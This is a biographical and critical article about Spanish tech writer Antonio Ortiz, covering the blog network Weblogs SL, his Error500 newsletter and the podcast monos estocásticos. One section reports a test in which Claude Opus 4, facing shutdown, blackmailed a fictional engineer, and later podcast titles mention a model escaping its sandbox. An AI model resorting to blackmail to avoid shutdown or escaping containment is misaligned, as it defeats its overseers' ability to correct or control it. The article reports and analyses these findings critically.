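# Antonio Ortiz: from Weblogs SL and Error500 to commentary on artificial intelligence

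## Who Antonio Ortiz is, and the company Weblogs SL

Antonio Ortiz Medina is a Spanish technology writer and podcaster who works in Málaga. Spanish readers know him for Weblogs SL, the company that published the technology site Xataka, and for Error500, his blog and newsletter, which the directory Reletter lists with articles from 2026. His main subject is now artificial intelligence, above all language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. He also covers AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The headline of his automatically compiled me.sh profile, *Antonio Ortiz Medina*, lists his current occupations as analyst, writer, populariser and trainer. He also presents the weekly podcast *monos estocásticos* ("stochastic monkeys") with the Xataka journalist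 Matías S. Zavia. The episode *Claude trae un avance criptográfico clave* is from its fifth season.

### How a blog network worked

A blog network is a company that publishes many specialised blogs with shared technology, management and advertising sales. Cervera, Estalella and colleagues (2006), in *La blogosfera hispana*, a collection of essays on blogging in Spanish, describe the blog as a trade in which the writer gave up nearly all control over the page's design for a page that was easy enough for anyone to update. The software put the newest post on top, gave each post a permanent link and let readers comment underneath. Starting a blog usually cost nothing, but earning money from one was harder because a person writing alone about cameras or comics had no means of finding advertisers. Blog networks grew out of this difficulty.

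Google's AdSense programme solved part of this problem. The blogger placed a box on the page, and Google filled it with advertisements that matched the blog's subject and shared the proceeds with the blogger. A bicycle shop in Barcelona that had never advertised in the press could now reach people reading about bicycles, and it paid only when the advertisement worked. Blogs with a narrower subject got better matches. Even so, Cervera and colleagues describe some Spanish blogs as only "almost" self-sufficient by 2006, with a monthly income close to their maintenance costs.

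Blog companies sought the more conventional advertising that newspapers and magazines depended on. They gathered blogs on different subjects and sold the advertising for all of them together, so the combined audience was large even where each blog's was small. Cervera and colleagues give two examples, the American Weblogs, Inc. and the Spanish Weblogs SL. Despite their similar names, the two companies were unconnected.

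The American company came first and was much larger. When America Online announced in October 2005 that it would buy Weblogs, Inc. for about $25 million, the network had some 80 sites, more than 100 bloggers and 30 million page views a month, as Gray reported in *AOL Buys Weblogs* (2005). Its titles included Engadget on gadgets, Autoblog on cars and Blogging Baby on small children. Weblogs SL eventually had a counterpart to each in Xataka, Motorpasión and Bebés y más.

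Spain was a small market for such a business. *La economía de los weblogs* (Larrañaga Rubio, 2007) puts all advertising on Spanish blogs at €650,000 in 2005 and €1.9 million in 2006, when it was only 0.6% of what advertisers spent on interactive media. In March 2007 Julio Alonso, the head of Weblogs SL, told a meeting of investors and entrepreneurs that a good blogger in Spain could earn more than €1,500 a month, though he had an interest in making blogging sound like a living. At €1,500 a month, the entire Spanish market of 2006 would have paid for roughly a hundred bloggers, without covering servers or sales staff.

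The audience was growing fast, though. Larrañaga Rubio cites surveys in which the share of Spanish internet users who had read a blog in the past month rose from 11.4% in 2004 to 39.5% in 2006. Under a fifth of the people in one 2007 survey rejected advertising on blogs, but 74% wanted it not to affect the blogger's objectivity.

That condition mattered daily because the company's writers reviewed products. Alonso spoke about it in March 2011 to a class at IE, a business school in Madrid, and a student published notes on the talk as *Our lecture with guest speaker Julio Alonso from Weblogs SL* (2011). Advertisers did not want their products next to bad reviews, but Alonso said the company would rather lose an advertisement in the short run than its readers in the long run. He also told the class he thought the blogs differed from newspapers and magazines because their writers were enthusiasts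 for the subject, while journalists often were not. Each blog drew a particular audience, and the company showed advertisers the figures for each one. Its own staff developed the blogs, and Alonso used the free tool Google Analytics to see which searches brought readers in and how long they stayed.

Some of those enthusiasts have written short accounts of themselves. Pedro Aznar started one of Spain's first blogs about Apple in 2005. He founded Applesfera the next year because, he writes in Xataka On's *Pedro Aznar*, he could not understand why nobody was talking about the brand. Alberto Carlos, in Xataka On's *Albertini*, recalls joining in 2008, "back when it was WeblogsSL". He wrote about television and comics for three of the network's blogs, first Zona Fandom and then also ¡Vaya Tele! and Papel en Blanco.

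Expert writing may not have been what earned the money. Larrañaga Rubio reports the view of Clay Shirky, an American writer on the internet, that the profit in narrow subjects came from the volume of pages rather than their quality. Shirky also expected new sites of this kind to find it harder to build an audience as competition grew. The student at IE had a doubt about Brazil, where the company had opened with its car title, Motorpasión. Brazil already had well-known specialist car magazines, in print and online, and the new blog often referred its readers to them, so the student wanted to ask what it was adding. The model had worked in Spain partly because Weblogs SL was early, and Alonso gave being first as one of his reasons for starting there.

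### From Xataka to more than thirty titles

Alonso spent ten years in management consulting before he turned to publishing. In *About me*, a page he last updated in March 2018, he dates his personal blog, Merodeando, to late 2003 and the start of Weblogs SL to 2005. Xataka began in 2004, according to Xataka On, the English-language edition it launched in 2024. Breiner (2015), in *'Desktop is the new print' as public goes mobile*, instead writes that Alonso started a blog in 2004 and that Xataka grew out of it a year later. Xataka's own date of 2004 is probably safer.

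Alonso told the class at IE that Weblogs SL had sales of $100 in its first month. In 2011 it still had no secretary. He said all the money for growth had come from inside the business, which he preferred because he wanted to avoid conflict with outsiders whose aims might differ from his.

By the spring of 2007 Weblogs SL had more than 20 blogs and over 4 million users, according to Larrañaga Rubio. Alonso had already compared blogs with established media by ranking the hundred most visited Spanish-language sites in July 2006. Four blogs were in the top fifty and three more in the next fifty. He left out El País, Yahoo, Google and some well-known blogs because he had no comparable data for them, so the ranking overstated the blogs' standing in some respects and understated it in others.

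The company then expanded abroad, opening three sites in Brazil in 2010 and one in Mexico, according to an undated article from the following years in Portada, a trade publication on Latin American and US Hispanic marketing. At the time of the article, Weblogs SL had nearly forty blogs, seven of them with more than a million users each, and its sites together ranked eighth among digital destinations in Spain. Alonso told Portada that the Americas were now the main priority. He had set up a company in Miami and planned to open an office there in June or July, with a team that would sell advertising directly to media agencies instead of through advertising networks. He planned to move there with Olga Palombi, who ran Social Media SL, which sold the network's advertising and social media services. The Americas brought in 10% of revenue, and the company aimed for 40% within two or three years.

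It is unclear how close the company came to that aim. By June 2015 it had reached Colombia as well as Mexico. Breiner reports that it had 36 websites and more than 13 million unique visitors a month, slightly more than the 12 million Portada had reported. By then, Alonso's immediate worry was that the audience was moving from desktop computers to phones. In 2018 his own page listed offices in Madrid but none in Miami.

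The business model described in Portada's article had also changed somewhat since 2005. Besides advertising space, the company sold branded content, which is material that a brand pays for and that resembles the publication's own articles. It also built corporate blogs for clients including Coca-Cola, the bank BBVA and L'Oréal. Alonso said that the company respected the line between editorial content and advertising.

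On his 2018 page, Alonso put the audience at over 62 million unique users a month across more than 30 publications. That is nearly five times the 13 million Breiner gave for 2015, under three years earlier, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Alonso's comes from Google Analytics, which tends to count a person with a phone and a laptop as two users, and Breiner gives no source for the 13 million.

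Sources also disagree about the size of the staff. Alonso wrote of an editorial team of more than 250 people, while Gutiérrez (2018), in *Acquisition of companies in the thematic web sector*, an analysis for the consultancy Baker Tilly, gives the company 13 employees. Neither explains the count, but most likely Gutiérrez counted people on the payroll and Alonso counted everyone who wrote for the company, most of them as outside contributors. The company's accounts support this. If all 250 had earned the €1,500 a month that Alonso once quoted for a good blogger, they would have cost about €4.5 million a year, nearly everything the company spent, so most of them must have written part-time or for less.

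### The sale to Webedia

In 2018 the French media group Webedia bought all of Weblogs SL. Gutiérrez puts the price at about €10 million and says the company had been valued at €21 million a few months earlier. He does not say who made that valuation or why the price was so much lower. His figures come from a firm that advises on company sales, not from the buyer or the seller.

According to the same analysis, the company's turnover had grown from €2 million in 2011 to around €5.5 million a year. The 2011 figure was slightly more than total advertising spending on Spanish blogs five years earlier. Profitability had gone up and down, and in 2017 the company made €878,103 in EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Webedia therefore paid a little over 11 times the previous year's EBITDA and less than twice annual turnover. At €21 million, the price would have been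 about 24 times EBITDA, which is high for a business that depended on advertising and had uneven results.

Part of Weblogs SL's income came from CM Nativos, a marketing joint venture it had created with the online newspaper El Confidencial to channel advertising to both. In 2017 CM Nativos brought Weblogs SL €1.3 million and El Confidencial €1.2 million.

Webedia already owned the film site SensaCine and the video game site 3DJuegos in Spain, and an agency that represented some of the country's best-known YouTubers. The purchase brought its reach to more than 70 million unique users a month. According to Gutiérrez, the main benefit was that advertisers could now buy websites, video, events and social media management from one group. The two companies were to operate separately until the end of 2018 and present a joint offer early in 2019.

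Xataka is still a Webedia title. Alonso listed Motorpasión among his main publications in March 2018, and Gutiérrez counted it as part of the company that Webedia bought. But Webedia (2025) announced in March of that year that it was acquiring the licence for Motorpasión and would "now manage" it, so the title must have left the group at some point in between.

### Ortiz's part in the company

None of these accounts of Weblogs SL identifies Ortiz as a founder. Gutiérrez names only Alonso as founder. Larrañaga Rubio calls Alonso "director and founder", and Alonso's own page describes him as "Founder and CEO" without mentioning Ortiz or any other colleague. Alonso's title does not rule out other founders, and Breiner writes that Alonso "and his partners" built the company. Ortiz could have been one of the founders, but Breiner's wording does not establish that he was.

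The best evidence for what Ortiz did is the headline of his me.sh profile, which describes him as "creador y director de estrategia de medios digitales" (creator and strategy director of digital media). The wording is probably his own, since it is in Spanish and the text below it is in English. The headline does not name Weblogs SL, and "creator" could refer to the company or to one or more of its titles. Aznar, for example, founded Applesfera but was not a founder of Weblogs SL. "Strategy director" sounds more like a management post in a group than the editorship of a single blog.

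The headline then introduces his work on AI with "ahora" ("now"), so Ortiz seems to regard the media job as finished. Me.sh doesn't state when the job began or ended or why he left, so it is unclear whether he left before the sale to Webedia, because of it, or some time afterwards. He did not break with the company's best-known title, for which he has written columns.

The rest of the profile needs more caution. Its "highlights" include a link to the FBI's news page, which has no evident connection with Ortiz and suggests that nobody checked the result. The profile also lists a background in engineering, without specifying a degree or branch, and an affiliation with the University of Málaga as a researcher. The engineering background is easy to believe, but the research would need a second source. Me.sh also reproduces some of his Twitter posts, which are at least in his own words. In one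 of them, he argues that when employees start using AI on their own, before their employer introduces it, they capture the productivity gain themselves, whereas an organisation that redesigns its processes takes the use of AI for granted.

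## His writing: the Error500 blog and newsletter, and columns for Xataka

Error500 is Ortiz's own publication, so it is a better guide to his opinions than anything he did at Weblogs SL. It is named after the code a web server returns when it fails internally.

### From blog to newsletter

Error500 started as a blog and now also goes out by email through Substack. In September 2026, Reletter listed the newsletter as four years old, which puts the move to Substack in about 2022. All issues are free.

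Reletter also counted 6,885 issues, but four years at the twice-weekly pace it lists would produce only about 400. Reletter doesn't explain the figure, but it almost certainly includes the old blog's archive, since Substack lets writers import posts from an earlier site.

That would leave roughly 6,500 posts from the blog. At one a day, they would have taken nearly 18 years, putting the start at about 2004, the year Xataka launched, but at three a day they would have taken only six. Ortiz therefore seems to have posted often for years, probably in short posts, but the start date can't be determined from the total.

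Ortiz now publishes much less often. The five latest issues listed on Reletter on 22 September 2026 went back about two months, and three were from September, so he was publishing less than twice a week that summer. The pieces can be fairly long. An essay on Claude from the spring is about a thousand words long and returns to subjects he had already covered on Error500. He credits its images to himself "con Magnific" (with Magnific, an AI image tool).

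Four of the five latest issues were about Claude, AI agents or AI glasses. The fifth, "Qué vio Ilya" ("What Ilya saw"), probably refers to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. After he helped remove the company's chief executive in 2023, people online began asking what he had seen. Ortiz begins the issue with a joke about paranoia from Saul Bellow's novel *Mr. Sammler's Planet* and admits that something in conspiracy theories attracts him more and more.

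It is hard to say when AI became Ortiz's main subject. He was writing about connected glasses in October 2024. In spring 2026 he pointed readers to a podcast episode from "hace años" (years ago) that explained how developers train chatbots, so his interest in AI goes back well before 2026, but the newsletter's description still lists AI last, after the digital world and innovation.

His other reading goes into a second newsletter, *Causas y Azares*, which he describes as a Sunday supplement with the week's best articles, important subjects that get too little attention and "alguna obsesión" (the odd obsession). Reletter listed 270 issues by June 2026. At one issue a week, that means he was probably sending it by the spring of 2021, about a year before Error500 moved to Substack. Recent titles dealt with what people lose when they stop reading long books, the most important dividing line in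 politics, and the McDonald's salad as an example of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose. Each issue opens with the links readers liked best the week before, such as articles on maps, Spanish salaries and the fall of Venice.

Ortiz's signed columns for Xataka, like Error500, record his opinions. His earlier work for Xataka's publisher is harder to trace. If he set strategy for its titles, as his me.sh headline suggests, much of that work would have had no byline.

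### Why Claude blackmailed

The Error500 essay *Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así* ("Claude is a blackmailer because the world made it that way") probably dates from May 2026. Its title plays on a line from "Soy rebelde", a 1971 hit for Jeanette. Ortiz wants to explain a test that Anthropic, Claude's maker, had described a year earlier. In the test, Claude Opus 4 was about to be shut down and had information about a fictional engineer's affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of attempts.

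Ortiz stresses that these were extreme laboratory conditions. He quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but sometimes took very harmful steps when it had no ethical option and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences for its goals.

Anthropic had considered two possible causes of Claude's tendency to blackmail, one in each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. In post-training, developers steer its behaviour with examples and human feedback that rewards some answers over others. Badly calibrated rewards in post-training could have taught Claude to blackmail. Ortiz finds this kind of failure easy to imagine, because rewarding a result without specifying how to reach it allows the end to justify the means. Alternatively, Claude could have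 picked up the tendency in pretraining, and the usual post-training could have been too weak to remove it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published the same week as Ortiz's Error500 essay, Anthropic settled on pretraining as the explanation, and Ortiz follows that conclusion. The internet is full of fiction in which an AI conspires, protects itself and betrays its creators, and a model learns this script like any other. If a test then tells the model it is about to be shut down and gives it a secret it could use, the model tends to complete the familiar story.

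Ortiz supports this with an idea from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, "desalineación autocumplida" (self-fulfilling misalignment). Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does and what its developers intend. Turner's idea is that written predictions of malign AI can help produce it. In an experiment that Turner cites, researchers taught a model during training that an AI called Pangolin speaks German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German.

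The Pangolin experiment makes the mechanism believable by showing that a model can act on a description it identifies as being about itself. But it doesn't support Ortiz's stronger claim that predicting a malign AI "basta" (is enough) to produce one. Speaking German is a harmless trait, and the researchers tied it to one name, whereas malign machines in fiction are rarely called Claude. A model's training text also includes many descriptions of helpful machines.

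His other evidence is how Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic first trained Claude on examples of correct behaviour in situations like the test, which had little effect. Claude improved much more when Anthropic rewrote the answers to include the ethical reasoning behind each decision. Examples that Anthropic calls "difficult advice" worked especially well. In these, a user wants something reasonable but would have to break rules or avoid oversight to get it, and the assistant gives a careful, reasoned reply. Anthropic used three million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word). It also added short stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Together, the stories and documents greatly reduced the blackmail.

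Ortiz concludes that Anthropic had to tell Claude better stories about what AI should be, and he calls this "una educación moral". That description fits the short stories well but the difficult advice less well, because those examples are about human users' dilemmas. They could have worked by improving Claude's ethical reasoning in general, whatever it had read about robots. Even if the stories accounted for most of the improvement, that wouldn't establish what caused the problem, because good examples could also correct a tendency that came from badly set rewards.

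Ortiz relies on Anthropic for both the explanation of the problem and the solution. He opens the Error500 essay by thanking the company for repeatedly publishing worrying findings about Claude, though most people read only the headline. This openness counts in Anthropic's favour, but Ortiz never mentions that blaming decades of science fiction is more comfortable for the company than blaming its own training rewards.

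He then extends the argument to politics, and this is its weakest step. He writes that chatbots lean centre-left because the people who produce most of their training text tend to be progressive. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Attempts to make it "anti woke" led to it calling itself "MechaHitler", but Ortiz gives more weight to the old leanings that remained and were hard to change. He expects models trained on the same high-quality texts to converge on a centre-left, socially progressive outlook that is sympathetic to the "abundance" agenda, which holds that governments should make it easier to build things such as housing and energy. He fears that this convergence, combined with safety filtering, will reduce cultural plurality as these systems spread through creative and intellectual work.

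He offers no measurements of the political lean. He also attributes it entirely to the training text, although he had just shown that a model's behaviour can come from either stage of training. The people who rate a chatbot's answers, and the companies that instruct them, could have political preferences too. Anthropic's result also gives some reason to doubt that models must converge. Three million tokens is tiny compared with the text used in pretraining, but together with the other documents it changed Claude's behaviour a great deal. A company that wanted a model with a different outlook could try the same approach. Grok is some evidence that this is difficult, but that attempt was clumsy, and a more careful one might turn out differently.

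Ortiz is more convincing on what to do about frightening fiction. He expects the best laboratories to make models that can cope with stories about evil machines, and he doesn't want people to stop writing them.

### Watermarks and a suspected columnist

In August 2026 Ortiz wrote about another Anthropic decision in "Claude, chivato" ("Claude, the snitch"). He begins with the invisible watermark the company had announced for text from new Claude models, which he considers one of the summer's main AI subjects.

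The watermark follows from the EU's AI Act. Anthropic signed a code of practice under the act, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and models it launches in the EU from 2 August 2026 add machine-readable marks to their output. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Media files Claude generates carry a digital signature in their metadata. In text, Claude embeds patterns Anthropic calls "imperceptible".

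Text watermarks usually work by slightly biasing each choice a language model makes among plausible next tokens, according to a secret rule. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count how often the text follows it. A long enough watermarked passage follows it too often to be chance. Short passages give weaker evidence, and rewriting can remove the pattern.

Even a reliable watermark can mislead about authorship. In an example from Axios, a communications team writes a press release and uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format it, but the release could still carry an AI signature. The watermark is evidence that Claude produced the wording, but it can't show who did the reporting or thinking.

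The same difficulty applies to the case that opens "La sospecha permanente" ("Permanent suspicion"), from early September. Ortiz thinks a columnist at one of Spain's big newspapers wrote several pieces with Claude, "al menos en una proporción importante" (at least to a significant extent). He became suspicious while reading a column a friend had shared. He doesn't name the columnist or the newspaper at the start.

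Someone who reads as much of Claude's prose as Ortiz does may well recognise it. But a columnist who uses Claude for research can pick up its habits, and a reader who is looking for those habits will find them in human writing too. A watermark would be firmer evidence, at least for columns written with the newly launched models. It still wouldn't show whether a columnist asked Claude for an entire article or wrote a draft and had Claude polish it, a difference most newspaper readers would probably care about.

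### Handing work to agents

Ortiz uses AI heavily in his own work. "Alguien tiene que tener la culpa" ("Someone has to be to blame"), from about 9 September, begins with his sense of kinship with Andrew Bird, who is also handing more and more tasks to AI agents. Bird uses OpenClaw, while Ortiz uses Hermes, largely to find and select content. *Causas y Azares* also consists of selected content, though an agent doesn't necessarily choose its articles.

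Hermes was then a new product, launched as open-source software in February 2026 by Nous Research, an AI laboratory in New York. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that it later overtook OpenClaw in a ranking of agents by daily token use on the AI-model platform OpenRouter. Some users complained that Hermes uses more tokens than it needs to, which would raise its ranking. Its attraction is that it can define new skills for itself and improve them. Such an agent can take over more of a writer's routine over time, and the writer may find it harder to know why it picked one article over another.

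### Camera glasses and a forecast from 2024

Around July 2026, Ortiz wrote a new essay revisiting his October 2024 prediction that connected glasses could arrive "primero poco a poco y al final de repente" (first little by little and in the end suddenly). The phrase echoes a character's explanation of how he went bankrupt in Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. Ortiz still valued some of the earlier piece's points, with reservations. He titled the new essay "El momento contra las gafas conectadas con IA que graban es ahora" ("The time to oppose connected AI glasses that record is now").

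The forecast is hard to test. Ortiz wrote that the glasses "could" arrive in this way, and the line he quotes gives no date or number of users. Because the forecast describes a slow start followed by a sudden jump, both weak and strong sales would fit it. Testing it would require a year by which the jump should have happened.

The line is also about how fast people would adopt the glasses, while much of the trouble by 2026 came from what wearers did with the cameras. OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Spark Privacy Violations and Legal Action* (2026) describes people using Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to film others secretly, often women, and sharing the videos online. Some footage was used to train AI, and workers had to view graphic material. Lawsuits followed over privacy breaches and unauthorised data sharing. This May 2026 entry is an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor and doesn't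 represent the organisation's official view, so it is a weaker source than the lawsuits would be.

None of this required the sudden jump in sales that was forecast. One person wearing the glasses can film hundreds of people who never agreed to it, so harm can begin while sales are still small. If sales do jump, rules will be harder to introduce, because many more people will already own the glasses and expect to wear them.

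## His spoken commentary: the podcast monos estocásticos, interviews and talks

On the podcast *monos estocásticos*, Ortiz and Matías S. Zavia discuss many of the subjects Ortiz writes about in Error500. They joke a lot, so a remark on the podcast is usually weaker evidence of what Ortiz thinks than a signed essay.

### How it began and what the name means

The first episode came out on 15 January 2023, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks earlier. Zavia was already a presenter of *Cupertino*, a podcast about Apple. The notes to one *Cupertino* episode, on the podcast platform Mumbler, include a request to subscribe to "el nuevo programa" (the new programme) on artificial intelligence. The notes are undated, but they mention the logo Jony Ive designed for King Charles's coronation, so they are probably from February 2023. Pod Engine lists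 the two presenters as the publisher, so the podcast seems to be their own, although both men have ties to Xataka.

The podcast's name plays on "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models that the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model strings words together using statistics about which words tend to go together, without reference to what they mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

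Ortiz and Zavia apply the phrase to themselves. In their description of the show, which also appears on its Podnews page, they promise to do everything that stochastic monkeys know how to do, which is to stitch together linguistic forms they have observed in "nuestros vastos datos de entrenamiento" (our vast training data). This is very close to the paper's definition but omits the part about meaning, which was the critics' main point. Without it, the joke could be aimed at the presenters, who repeat what they have read, or at the critics, since people also learn to talk from what they hear. Zavia also applies the phrase to the listeners, opening with a greeting to "todos los monos estocásticos" (all the stochastic monkeys).

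### A Thursday episode

A new episode comes out every Thursday. The fifth season began on 27 August 2026 with *OpenAI y Anthropic están perdiendo la carrera de la IA*, and the presenters hadn't missed a week by 3 December, when they released its fifteenth episode. The previous season had fifty episodes. Cuonda, a Spanish-language podcast network, hosts the show, which is also on YouTube, Spotify and other common apps. Most episodes last well over an hour.

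Zavia starts by announcing that this is the favourite podcast of people in the news, such as the jury in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asks Ortiz how he is or what he thinks, and Ortiz replies with a mock-solemn monologue that often eventually turns to AI. The week's news follows. On 29 October it included new models from OpenAI and China, Anthropic's stock market flotation, Microsoft's offer of voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, and Pangram, an AI detector that had caused upheaval in French and Spanish literary prizes.

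The podcast has a regular section called "Puerta grande o enfermería" (main gate or infirmary). The phrase comes from bullfighting, where a triumphant matador leaves through the main gate and an injured one goes to the infirmary. In the 3 December episode, the items were an AI song and Uber, agents that work through the holidays, facial recognition in DIY shops and telescopes for Claude. The episode ended with a song called "Se ha roto el cifrado" ("The encryption has been broken").

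The episode of 29 October exists in two versions. *¿P = NP?* lasts 78 minutes and includes an item on OpenAI's announcement that it had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with their size. *Nada es seguro por culpa de la IA* ("Nothing is safe because of AI") lasts 67 minutes and lacks that item, so the presenters either added it late or took it out. The longer version's title goes further than the news, because refuting the hypothesis would not show that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

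Most of the sponsors have little to do with AI. They include a ham shop, a mattress maker, the privacy service Proton VPN and the investment manager Indexa Capital. The presenters read at least some of the advertisements themselves. In May 2026 one of them, apparently Ortiz, told listeners that they both used Indexa. The sponsor's text in *Claude Opus 5.5 es fantástico y trae una nueva era*, from 1 October, recommends Indexa as a way to invest in the S&P 500, "where all the companies we normally talk about are".

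Two sponsors are closer to the podcast's subject. NVIDIA, which makes the chips on which many AI models run, sponsors a section on running free models on one's own computer. On 26 November the presenters discussed Jensen Huang's return to NVIDIA and the company's rivalry with Anthropic, and the following week they ran an NVIDIA section. Magnific, the image tool Ortiz credits in Error500, sponsored the episode of 15 October 2026. About a year earlier, the podcast had interviewed Joaquín Cuenca, chief executive of Freepik, the company behind Magnific. The episode notes name the sponsors, so listeners can at least take these connections into account.

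### How large the audience is

The directories give different episode counts for the podcast, and most of the differences have simple explanations. Rephonic listed 140 episodes of *monos estocásticos* in June 2026, and Pod Engine listed 190 in November. Rephonic's count was probably about seven months old, because its newest episodes dealt with events of autumn 2025, such as the launch of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Roughly fifty Thursdays passed between those episodes and Pod Engine's count. By then the presenters had made 190 episodes in just under 200 weeks, so they had skipped only about ten weeks.

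The podcast had 254 ratings on Podnews in February 2026 and 307 on Rephonic in June, with an average of 4.6 out of 5 both times. Pod Engine's count of 209 in November is lower because it includes only Spotify and the American version of Apple Podcasts, where the show had three ratings.

None of these figures gives the number of listeners. Pod Engine recorded 165,749 YouTube views on 3 July 2025. If that was the channel's total, the average was about 1,400 views an episode, but many people presumably listen in an audio app. Cuonda counts downloads for the presenters. Rephonic shows chart positions in six countries, the highest being 80th among technology news podcasts in Italy, but none for Spain, where most of the audience probably is.

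### Feared dangers and a $14 microphone

At the start of *ANTHROPIC EN JAQUE*, the episode of 15 October 2026, Ortiz contrasted the AI dangers people had imagined with the ones in the news. Zavia had dedicated the episode to a Peruvian politician called Hitler Mussolini who had just won a district election. Ortiz noticed that the man wore a stained sports shirt in his publicity photograph and wondered whether this was a sophisticated strategy. He said that campaigns are four-dimensional chess in theory, but that reality turns out to be more prosaic.

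He thought the same was true of AI. OpenAI had just reported a case, in which the FBI had to intervene, of a man suspected of bugging meetings at its offices with a $14 device from AliExpress. Ortiz called it "mucho más prosaico y más cutre" (much more prosaic and shabbier) than anyone had imagined. In his view, people had kept anticipating high-level geopolitical disputes and systems that surpass us, that we don't understand and that end up overthrowing us. Zavia accused OpenAI of using the affair for marketing and joked that the spy might be working for the Saudi government.

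Ortiz then discussed elections. People had feared deepfakes and legions of highly persuasive bots that would talk voters into serving the interests of foreign powers. In practice, he said, people were arguing, especially on the social network Bluesky, about a photograph of Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the president of the Madrid region. The contrast surprised him a little.

This was a comic opening, and Ortiz didn't say that the larger dangers were unreal. It would be weak as a serious argument, because a $14 microphone can pick up the same secrets as an expensive one, and spying on a leading AI company may well be part of the geopolitical contest he was comparing it with. The fear of systems that overthrow people is mostly about future models, so we can't learn much about it from one week's news.

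His point about elections looked weaker within three weeks, when press reports on the US midterms of November 2026 described AI-made political advertising, including deepfakes. At least one of the dangers he had listed was already part of a real campaign. An advertisement that a campaign pays for is still very different from a foreign army of bots, so his doubts about the bots hold up better than his doubts about deepfakes. It is also hard to know how many votes such an advertisement changes.

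The podcast had also covered events closer to the ones feared. According to its title, the last episode of the fourth season was about ChatGPT escaping from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model, and settling down to watch a shopping channel. The recent episodes shown with *Instinct es el agente IA del momento* include a long discussion in early September of a major incident at OpenAI, and another later that month on slowing AI down before it learns to improve itself. These titles mix alarm with jokes, so they aren't enough to tell whether Ortiz wants AI development to slow down.

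He referred to AI's dangers again on 3 December, in the monos estocásticos episode about cryptography. Zavia had opened with the news that Belgian scientists had used AI to make alcohol-free beer taste like the real thing. Ortiz said the media now dwelt heavily on AI's dangers and most negative aspects, and that these happy Belgians made a welcome change. He didn't say the coverage was wrong, and went straight on to joke about Belgian food, saying that if the scientists could do the same for chips with mayonnaise, it would probably be the best invention since Ozempic.

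The main subject that week was a rumour that Anthropic had made an advance against encryption. The presenters first explain public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. Some of these systems are secure because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. The presenters use a sudoku to explain the related question of P and NP, since a completed grid is much quicker to check than to fill in. According to the chapter headings, one chapter explains why there is no reason to panic, and another covers a 14-day pause in the training of Anthropic's next model. Neither heading can be credited to Ortiz in particular.

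The week before, in *Una IA demuestra la hipótesis de Riemann*, the presenters had discussed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Zavia brought up the proof in the opening minutes and regretted not having mentioned it at a Christmas dinner, although it was the subject of the week. Ortiz had led into it by noting that Jensen Huang, one of the most powerful men in the world, had apologised, and by proposing that the two of them also show some repentance to seem the humblest podcasters in Spain.

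The title of the shorter version of the 29 October episode openly casts doubt on warnings from the AI industry. It reads that nothing is safe because of AI, "and we have it from someone who makes and sells AI". This is probably Sam Altman, whose "bugpocalipsis" (an apocalypse of software bugs) appears in the subtitle alongside critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Zavia had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's marketing two weeks earlier. Ortiz may agree with him, but a title they share doesn't establish that.

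### AI care for the elderly

Ortiz was more serious in *ChatGPT vuelve a ser mejor que Claude* (7 May 2026), when he talked about South Korea's use of AI to look after old people. The transcript is garbled and has no speaker labels, but the speaker addresses "Mati", so he is almost certainly Ortiz.

South Korea interested Ortiz because its population is ageing faster than others, and he expects most of the world to follow. As families have fewer children, governments must spend more on pensions and health care, and more old people live alone. He admitted that his first instinct was to disapprove of leaving their care to AI, perhaps because Spain has a more family-centred culture. He changed his mind after reading a report in *The New York Times*.

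He described three uses from the report. The first is a chatbot that keeps people company, helps with practical matters such as money, and checks what they say for signs of a medical emergency. The second is a program called Superbrain, which gives them exercises intended to slow cognitive decline. The third is a set of reminders about medicines, chronic illnesses and doctors' appointments. Ortiz said the report suggested that mental health problems were being caught earlier. He also said the users, whose opinion he thought should count most, were very satisfied. One user said the system had saved their life by recognising a medical crisis.

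Ortiz concluded that entirely human company, in a family or a community, would be better for old people, but that this looks hard to achieve for many of them and the chatbot is better than nothing. He had mixed feelings and chose to look at the positive side. Zavia agreed that it wasn't sad once you knew the situation in these countries, and mentioned the cost of round-the-clock care for people with dementia.

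Ortiz's argument is strong when the chatbot is compared with what someone who is alone has today. It is weaker over twenty years, because a government that has a cheap chatbot may put less effort into providing human carers, and the chatbot would then have helped create the shortage that justifies it. Users' satisfaction doesn't settle the question, because they can only compare the service with what they had before.

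Ortiz described one political story in which the rich keep human teachers and everyone else gets automatic systems, and an opposing one in which AI gives people some access to teaching or medical advice they would otherwise lack. He expected the two stories to divide people along ideological lines and did not choose between them. He also said that countries that grow old before they grow rich will have the hardest time.

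The same episode later returned to medicine, discussing results in which AI models made the right call in emergency triage 67% of the time, against 50 to 55% for doctors. According to a machine-written summary, Ortiz said this was because the AI was better at recognising patterns. The summary may be unreliable, because it also puts Chinese models four to eight months ahead of Western ones, which is almost certainly the wrong way round.

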